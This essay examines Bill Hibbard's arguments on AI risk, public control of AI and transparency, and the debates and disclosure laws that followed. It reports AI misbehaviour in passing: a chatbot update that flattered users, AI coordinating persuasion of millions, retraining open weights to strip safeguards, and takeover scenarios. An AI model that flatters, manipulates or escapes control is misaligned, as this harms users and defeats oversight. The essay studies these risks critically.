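In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard distinguished a technical risk, that AI escapes all human control, from a political risk, that AI lets a small group dominate everyone else. He feared the political risk more, and was less worried about a machine that failed to learn human values than about one that learned the values of its "wealthy and powerful human masters" and served only them. He thought experts who dismissed the dangers of AI had considered only loss of control, which they didn't take seriously, and had overlooked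 domination. He had already called for a public debate in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, a 2010 opinion article, and asked that the debate not rest on "fantastic movie plots" or on assurances.

Muehlhauser shared the political concern but thought the technical problem might be just as hard. He argued that billions of a superintelligence's possible goals would lead to human extinction, and he compared getting the first superintelligence to pursue human values to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. He also doubted that anyone could say precisely what an instruction to satisfy human values meant. Whoever wrote it would have to decide whether uploaded or heavily enhanced people count as human, and how to combine the preferences of people who disagree.

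Hibbard replied that the target was larger than this suggested. He argued that nearly every reasonable person regards extinction as close to the worst possible outcome, so a machine that combined people's values even imperfectly would avoid it. Muehlhauser objected that most people think there are fates worse than death, and that many would prefer extinction to the status quo, at least if it came without much suffering. Hibbard changed "maximally negative" to "nearly maximal", but answered that people generally prefer death only under duress, which a powerful machine could relieve. He was probably right that too few people want humanity to end for their wishes to decide the matter. But he assumed that the machine would already aim to act on people's values, and Muehlhauser mainly doubted whether engineers could give it that aim. Hibbard admitted that he had no proof and attributed the disagreement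 to "our different intuitions."

Muehlhauser wanted safety research to speed up and research on AI's capabilities to slow down. Hibbard's better reply was that doing this worldwide would itself take an intense political effort, as would making every developer use a safe design once somebody had found one. He compared the problem to economic stability. Governments largely know how to achieve it, by limiting debt and enforcing honest accounting, but they have great trouble imposing the limits.

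Hibbard thought a slowdown was impossible because businesses, armies, politicians and medical researchers all had strong reasons to press ahead. Muehlhauser was less sure. He thought a few leading researchers might change their minds, as Joseph Rotblat did when he left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. Governments might also come to treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, although he warned that this could start an arms race instead. The warning also applies to Hibbard's campaign to tell the public that the technology is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, since a government that believed this might decide to get it first.

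The two risks are also connected, though neither Hibbard nor Muehlhauser spelled out how. A machine can serve a small group faithfully only if its builders have managed to give it that group's goals. Hibbard's political danger therefore depends on considerable progress on Muehlhauser's technical problem, and every advance in making machines do what their owners want makes it more important who owns them.

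One reader of the published dialogue thought domination by a selfish group was a much lesser evil than extinction. Even such a group would care a little about outsiders, the reader argued, so its machine might devote 0.001 per cent of its resources to them, which would still be a lot if the resources were vast enough. The reader also expected people to abandon any AI project that seemed unfair. Another reader suggested testing this claim by replacing "AI project" with "company". That is a good reply, because people routinely work for firms whose profits go to others. The figure of 0.001 per cent is also a guess, and the argument does not account for the possibility that rulers who no longer needed their subjects would mistreat them.

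Muehlhauser also questioned the plan to educate the public, asking whether the masses could make wise decisions with such complex information. He thought history suggested that the answer "may be 'No.'" Hibbard conceded that the public's lack of wisdom was frustrating, but pointed to the successes of the environmental, consumer safety, civil rights and arms control movements. He thought a movement for AI that benefits everyone could start from existing worries about privacy and about workers whose skills become obsolete.

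Most of those movements fought harms that people could already see, such as dirty rivers and unsafe cars, and could correct their mistakes as they went. Arms control is a closer parallel because it aimed to prevent a war that had not happened, though its supporters could at least point to Hiroshima. Muehlhauser's doubt is not an argument for rule by experts, since he thought they might reason just as poorly. Hibbard acknowledged that he had written letters to the *New York Times* about the political risk but had "not been very effective in reaching the broader culture."

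### Who took up the paper

The 2008 paper does not seem to have reached many specialists either. Hibbard cites it in his own *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, but citations by others are hard to find. *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, from about April 2012, includes his 2001 column, his 2002 book and the 2005 essay, but not this paper. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a long survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, cites eight of his works but not this one.

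The likely reason is that the 2005 essay already contained most of the argument, under a title that made its subject plain. The journal's obscurity is probably not the reason, since the bibliography and the survey both include other articles from the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. The paper's ideas therefore reached other writers mainly through Hibbard's other work, including "Open Source AI", which the survey mentions for its proposal to develop AI openly alongside regulation.

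Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the 2005 essay as a call for international regulation but remark that Hibbard "does not go into much detail." The criticism is fair, and it applies even more to the 2008 paper, which leaves out the treaties. They still rank regulation among the most promising responses for the medium term, but argue that making some AI systems safe is not enough if others can still do great harm. They acknowledge that AI might give its controllers overwhelming power, then turn to machines that misbehave despite their owners' good intentions. Hibbard complained that experts treated the danger of domination by a small group in much the same way.

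Other proposals in the survey show what the missing detail might look like. Hughes wanted state agencies to regulate advanced AI as they regulate earlier technologies, with governments cooperating worldwide. Richard Posner, an American judge, suggested a federal board that would review dangerous research projects and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. Wilson's proposal, which Sotala and Yampolskiy call possibly the most detailed, would set up a treaty body of experts. If the experts agreed that a line of research gave reasonable cause for concern, member states would have to regulate it or even temporarily prohibit it.

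Posner's board and Wilson's treaty body would have the powers that Hibbard's scheme lacks, but they would judge danger, which specialists are reasonably well placed to do. Neither would decide what a super-intelligent machine ought to value. Hibbard thought everyone should decide that, and an expert panel has no special claim to make the decision.

### Asking the public and obeying it

AI companies have since tried asking members of the public what values AI should have. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, which overlapped by roughly half with the principles its staff had written. When it released Claude 3 the following year, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research.

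In 2025, OpenAI ran a geographically wider comparison. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and checked their answers against its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it wants. The company reported broad agreement and revised the document in response to some of the disagreements.

These exercises resolve part of Muehlhauser's doubt by showing that ordinary people can give usable answers to questions about how a machine should behave. A survey may even reveal their views on AI better than an election does, because voters have to choose a candidate based on dozens of issues at once. But the questions were about chatbots, which their makers can revise a month later, not about a superintelligent AI that might outlast every government.

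They were also only consultations, which gave the public much less control than Hibbard had in mind. The companies chose whom to ask and how to use the answers, and they could have discarded all of them. The public's choice would bind a developer only if a law required the developer to follow it and some authority had the power to stop a model that did not comply. Without such a law, the final decision stays with the owners of the technology, whose power Hibbard most wanted to limit.

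## Transparency: why the public should be able to see how AI is built

Hibbard's social contract paper leaves the final decision about powerful AI to voters but gives them no way to find out what its builders are doing. Hibbard addressed this gap two months later in *Open Source AI*, a March 2008 workshop paper where he argued that developers should publish their designs so that anyone can study them. He connected the two papers in a 2018 lecture, saying that AI would bring some radical new social contract and that his call for transparency meant only that everyone "has a right to read the contract" and comment on it.

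### Three arguments for open designs

Hibbard's first argument for transparency is that it protects against corruption. Specialists who act for other people, as elected officials do for voters and executives do for shareholders, may put their own interests first. The usual safeguard is to let the people they represent see their decisions. Hibbard argues that superhuman AI will affect everyone, so the people who design and pay for it represent all of humanity "whether they like it or not". Current law doesn't recognise this role, so they may feel no duty to the public, and even those who do will face intense temptation. He wants the law to recognise them as humanity's agents, which he thinks would require openness, including open-source designs.

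The word "agents" claims too much. A factory owner whose smoke drifts over a town owes the town something but doesn't act on its behalf. Hibbard's case for transparency doesn't depend on the word, because people affected by AI still need to know how it is built, as the town needs to know what is in the smoke. A larger difficulty is that the public can't dismiss a company's engineers the way voters can remove an official whose conduct they dislike. Openness is therefore not enough without the regulation Hibbard had called for in January, and regulators need openness to know what to regulate.

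His second argument, that many people should search AI designs for errors, grew out of a dispute about proof. Yudkowsky wanted a design for a machine that would provably stay friendly to humans however much it rewrote itself. *Technical definitions of FAI*, a January 2005 post to the SL4 mailing list, divides that task into specifying properties that a self-improving machine could provably keep, designing a machine that proves it will keep one, and finding a reliable way to translate human intentions into such a property.

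In September 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, published an argument that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard sided with Legg. He argued that an AI's intentions exist in physical hardware, so a proof that they will last must also prove that the AI can maintain that hardware.

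This objection is weaker than Hibbard thought. Engineers can prove that a program has some property *provided that* the hardware runs it correctly, and the 2005 post allowed for similar conditional proofs. A machine that rebuilds its own hardware might violate that condition, but a conditional proof would still be useful. Legg's argument also fails, according to *On the possible futility of friendly AI research*, a 2016 blog post that is itself pessimistic about such proofs. A reader commented there that researchers could assume that an AI is powerful and prove only that it is safe.

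Later work supports a middle position. Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use the theorem to argue that no universal test for alignment can exist. They add that developers could still build provably aligned systems from operations already proved to be aligned.

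Hibbard's case for openness holds whether or not anyone can prove that a design is safe. If nobody can, he wants as many intelligent people as possible to look for its flaws. If somebody offers a proof, other people must check it for mistakes and confirm that the program meets the proof's conditions. Software can now check every step of a formal proof, but people still have to judge whether the property it proves is the one they wanted. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how users can trust an unsafe system because their evidence is incomplete or their theory rests on a false assumption. Outside readers are well placed to notice both problems.

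Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it carefully. The Heartbleed bug went unnoticed for two years in OpenSSL, an open-source program that protected much of the web's traffic. Modern AI adds a difficulty that Hibbard did not discuss in 2008. A language model's behaviour comes mainly from its weights, billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can read them the way they read source code. Outsiders who have the weights can still experiment on the model more freely than they could through a company's website.

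Hibbard's third argument is that openness would make the politics of AI more cooperative by reassuring people that they and the experts they trust have a part in the decisions. He wrote that the long-time leader of the Singularity Institute, by contrast, had expressed contempt for public opinion and politics while insisting that AI must obey strict constraints. Hibbard asked who would enforce those constraints if not governments, and wondered whether the institute meant to build a friendly AI that would take control before governments could react.

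Hibbard's evidence came from Vis5D, the visualisation program he made open source in 1989. None of his fears about releasing it came true. Users were generous with help, and their mailing lists never had a "flame war", while a proprietary system in his own department caused mistrust. Hibbard calls this evidence "anecdotal", and it is also an easy case, because nobody could have used a weather visualisation program to dominate anyone else. His website, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, has a better parallel. There he quotes a report of a February 2008 talk in which the geneticist Craig Venter blamed the problems with genetically modified crops partly on too little transparency and regulation. Hibbard added that the same logic applies to AI.

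### Careless builders, fast takeoffs and nuclear secrets

A published design is also available to people who would misuse it. In 2008 Hibbard replied that competent, well-meaning developers must out-compete the others, and that their AIs would then stop the harmful ones.

The blogger Scott Alexander challenged this kind of answer in *Should AI Be Open?* (December 2015), published just after the founding of OpenAI, which then planned to share its work. He worried less about villains than about careless people. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests. Dr. Amoral is faster, so Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join her. If she publishes her work as she goes, he can download it and switch on the AI while she is still testing.

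The example shows why Hibbard's 2008 reply is inadequate, since careful developers can't out-compete careless ones if care slows them down. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Hibbard responded by asking how anyone would know that Dr. Good really was good. He also gave a new answer to misuse, arguing that governments could detect and stop secret projects because powerful AI needs a great deal of computing power and has to interact with the world to learn. By November he had accepted the objection as "valid", and he wrote in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) that transparency must come with a detection effort like the one governments already make for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

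Detection would work much better against someone who trains a large system from scratch than against someone who downloads a finished one, because running or adapting a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. In 2017 Hibbard added that bad actors would gain little from algorithms without data. That is a reasonable point about algorithms, but a model's weights already contain what it learned from its data.

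In *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016), Hibbard asked supporters to publicise his new petition for transparent AI. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied in March 2016 that the petition combined two separate demands. She supported transparency about what AI is used for and how it works but thought that open-sourcing advanced AI would be dangerous. A few days earlier, Hibbard (2016) had speculated in an email that transparency might depend on scale, with monitoring or inspection for systems that use enough computing power. This would have partly met her concern, but he continued to ask for open source.

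Ben Goertzel, who wrote the petition with Hibbard, thought the case for openness depended on how AI would develop. In *Transparent AGI* (2016), he accepted that secrecy might make sense if a single trick could produce a powerful machine and the group that knew the trick was trustworthy. But he expected AI to be a complicated system built over years, whose secrets would leak as employees changed jobs. He admitted that he had no "knockout argument" for openness. His point about leaks doesn't defeat Alexander's argument, because Dr. Good only needs to keep her secret until she has finished testing.

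The second objection is that if an AI went from human level to vastly superhuman in weeks, the public would have no time to act on what it learned. Alexander thought such a jump was possible because evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from there to people with nuclear weapons. He suggested that once researchers had the basic principles, they might get the rest by adding more simulated neurons.

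In 2008 Hibbard expected AI to progress gradually to human level, with talking computers and household robots giving people time to think about what was coming. That has held up fairly well for talking computers, since chatbots had hundreds of millions of users and had become a political issue before anyone built a superintelligence. He also expected "years or even decades" between human-level AI and an explosion of intelligence, because a mind must spend time learning from the world. In a 2018 profile in *On Wisconsin*, his university's alumni magazine, he deferred to Kurzweil's dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, a gap of sixteen years. Hibbard's ally Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, expected the gap to be significantly shorter.

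Hibbard's 2016 reply to Alexander included an argument from anatomy. Mammal brains vary in volume by a factor of more than 10,000, yet signals in all of them can cross the network in about 2.6 steps, because neurons in larger brains have more connections. By a rough estimate that is not Hibbard's, a signal crosses a randomly wired network of *N* neurons with *k* connections each in log *N* / log *k* steps. To keep this at 2.6 while *N* grows 10,000-fold, *k* must grow about 35-fold, so the total number of connections grows about 350,000-fold. Bigger minds would then be disproportionately expensive. But the argument assumes that artificial minds have to be wired like mammal brains, and it leaves out software improvements.

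Hibbard also assumed in 2008 that democratic governments control far greater technological resources than any other institution and would therefore win the race with an open design. This has turned out to be wrong about AI, since private companies own most of the largest AI computing clusters. By 2023 Hibbard himself was writing that companies in the advertising business did the most advanced research. Governments can still tax, license or shut down a company whose computers are more powerful than their own, but only while the company still has to obey them.

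The third objection is that secrecy seems to have worked for nuclear weapons. Hibbard replied that those weapons are useful only for killing, so the leaders who control them have reasons not to use them. A small group that used AI selfishly would gain power without losing productive capacity, and could use the AI to stop anyone else from building one. This is a good argument against trusting whoever holds the secret, but it doesn't show that sharing the secret is safe. Alexander imagined a bomb that anyone could build from car parts, and that usually destroyed a hemisphere if built wrongly. Nobody should publish the design of such a bomb, even if the government that had it was untrustworthy.

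The nuclear comparison also gives only limited support to secrecy. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with the help of stolen designs. Since then, controls on uranium and plutonium have probably done more than secrecy to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Hibbard's plan to watch for large concentrations of computing power resembles those controls, and governments could adopt it whether or not developers published their code.

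### What Hibbard asked developers to disclose

"Transparency" can refer to at least four kinds of information. Developers can publish a model's code or weights, which let outsiders examine or run it. They can also disclose the values they tried to train into it, what its owner uses it for, such as selling products or winning an election, and incidents in which it caused harm or nearly did. Publishing one kind may reveal little about the others. For example, a company could release a model's weights without telling anyone that it used the model to influence voters.

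Hibbard's arguments for transparency support different disclosures. People need a system's code or weights to search for errors, but his argument about corruption is mostly a reason to disclose the system's purposes and values, since it concerns whose interests the system serves.

In *AI Development Should Be More Transparent* (2015), Hibbard appealed for transparency only in general terms. He acknowledged that companies had valid reasons for secrecy and asked for a balance between their interests and the public's. In March 2016, in *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues asked more specifically for transparency about "what AI is used for and how it works". They wanted the world's computer scientists to find flaws in AI as the Linux community does in its operating system, and they wanted people to notice when a chatbot was trying to persuade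 them. The accompanying petition, *Transparent AI*, asked for AI's development and use to be as open as possible.

Hibbard came to worry most about AI persuading people. In a submission published by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in September 2016, he predicted that AI systems would coordinate subtle persuasion across hundreds of millions of users to influence economic and political decisions. He asked for disclosure of the "purpose and means" of all advanced AI.

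Hibbard made the same demand when the Future of Life Institute published its 23 Asilomar principles for AI in early 2017, and he refused to sign them. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), he called two of the principles helpful but "much too narrow". One was that people should be able to find out why an AI had caused harm, and the other was that AI used in judicial decisions should be able to explain itself.

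Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that cheated on emissions tests, and Hibbard often cited this as proof that even respectable companies hide wrongdoing in secret code. But investigators first caught the cheating by measuring exhaust on the road, without seeing the code. The case therefore supports independent testing at least as well as it supports open source.

Hibbard made his most detailed proposal in *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent*, a May 2023 article that the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* both rejected. The proposal would require disclosure of the source code, design documents, and training procedures of any AI that communicates with the public online, along with the "goals and instructions" its owners and operators give it. Governments would cut off any system that did not comply. Hibbard opposed using auditors who keep the details secret, because companies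 often capture their regulators and he thought the stakes too high to trust any small group. The rule would not cover systems that never communicate with the public, such as a military planning system or a model that a company uses only for its own research.

| Hibbard's text | Code or weights | Trained-in values | Purpose | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Open Source AI", 2008 | Yes | Only as far as the design shows them | Partly, as developers' decisions | No |
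| Article, 2015 | No | No | General appeal only | No |
| Article and petition, 2016 | Yes | Not separately | Yes | No |
| White House submission, 2016 | "Means", not defined | Not separately | Yes | No |
| Asilomar response, 2017 | "Means", including algorithms | Not separately | Yes | Helpful but too narrow |
| Article, 2023 | Source code; weights not named | Yes | Yes | No |

### What developers disclose now

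Hibbard's website links to a June 2025 call for AI transparency by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wanted developers to publish how they test for and reduce serious risks, which is much less than Hibbard had asked for. The laws now in force are closer to Amodei's proposal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The public can't obtain the incident reports under the state's public records law and will get only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

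The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers must publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation that includes "what the model is designed to optimise for", which is close to Hibbard's reinforcement values. But providers give this documentation to regulators on request, and the regulators must keep it confidential. Providers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Both laws rely partly on the kind of closed oversight that Hibbard rejected in 2023, though a regulator can demand answers that a member of the public could not get.

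Companies have disclosed more about values than the law requires. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and in January 2026 Anthropic published a long constitution for its Claude models, though it noted that some specialised models don't fully fit it. These documents describe the values a company intends, but training may produce different ones. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that flattered users, even though the Model Spec already prohibited flattery. Hibbard's demand for disclosure of training procedures would have covered the reward that contributed to this behaviour. OpenAI described that reward only afterwards.

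Open-weight models come closest to the open-source AI discussed in 2008. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, and OpenAI released two open-weight models that August. Neither company published its training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, releases the training data and code for its OLMo models along with the weights. Outsiders can study all these models closely, but they can also retrain them to remove their safeguards, and developers can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. So far nobody has used an open-weight model to cause the kind of disaster Alexander feared. This is only weak evidence against him, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones and his argument was about the first superhuman AI.

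Developers disclose least about the purpose of their AI, which Hibbard asked about most persistently. SB 53 makes them list a model's intended uses, but a general list would not reveal an instruction to promote a product or a political view. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and started publishing them. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT and promised that they would not influence the chatbot's answers. Users can see which messages are labelled as advertisements, but they can't inspect the model's training or its full instructions to check whether OpenAI is keeping its promise.
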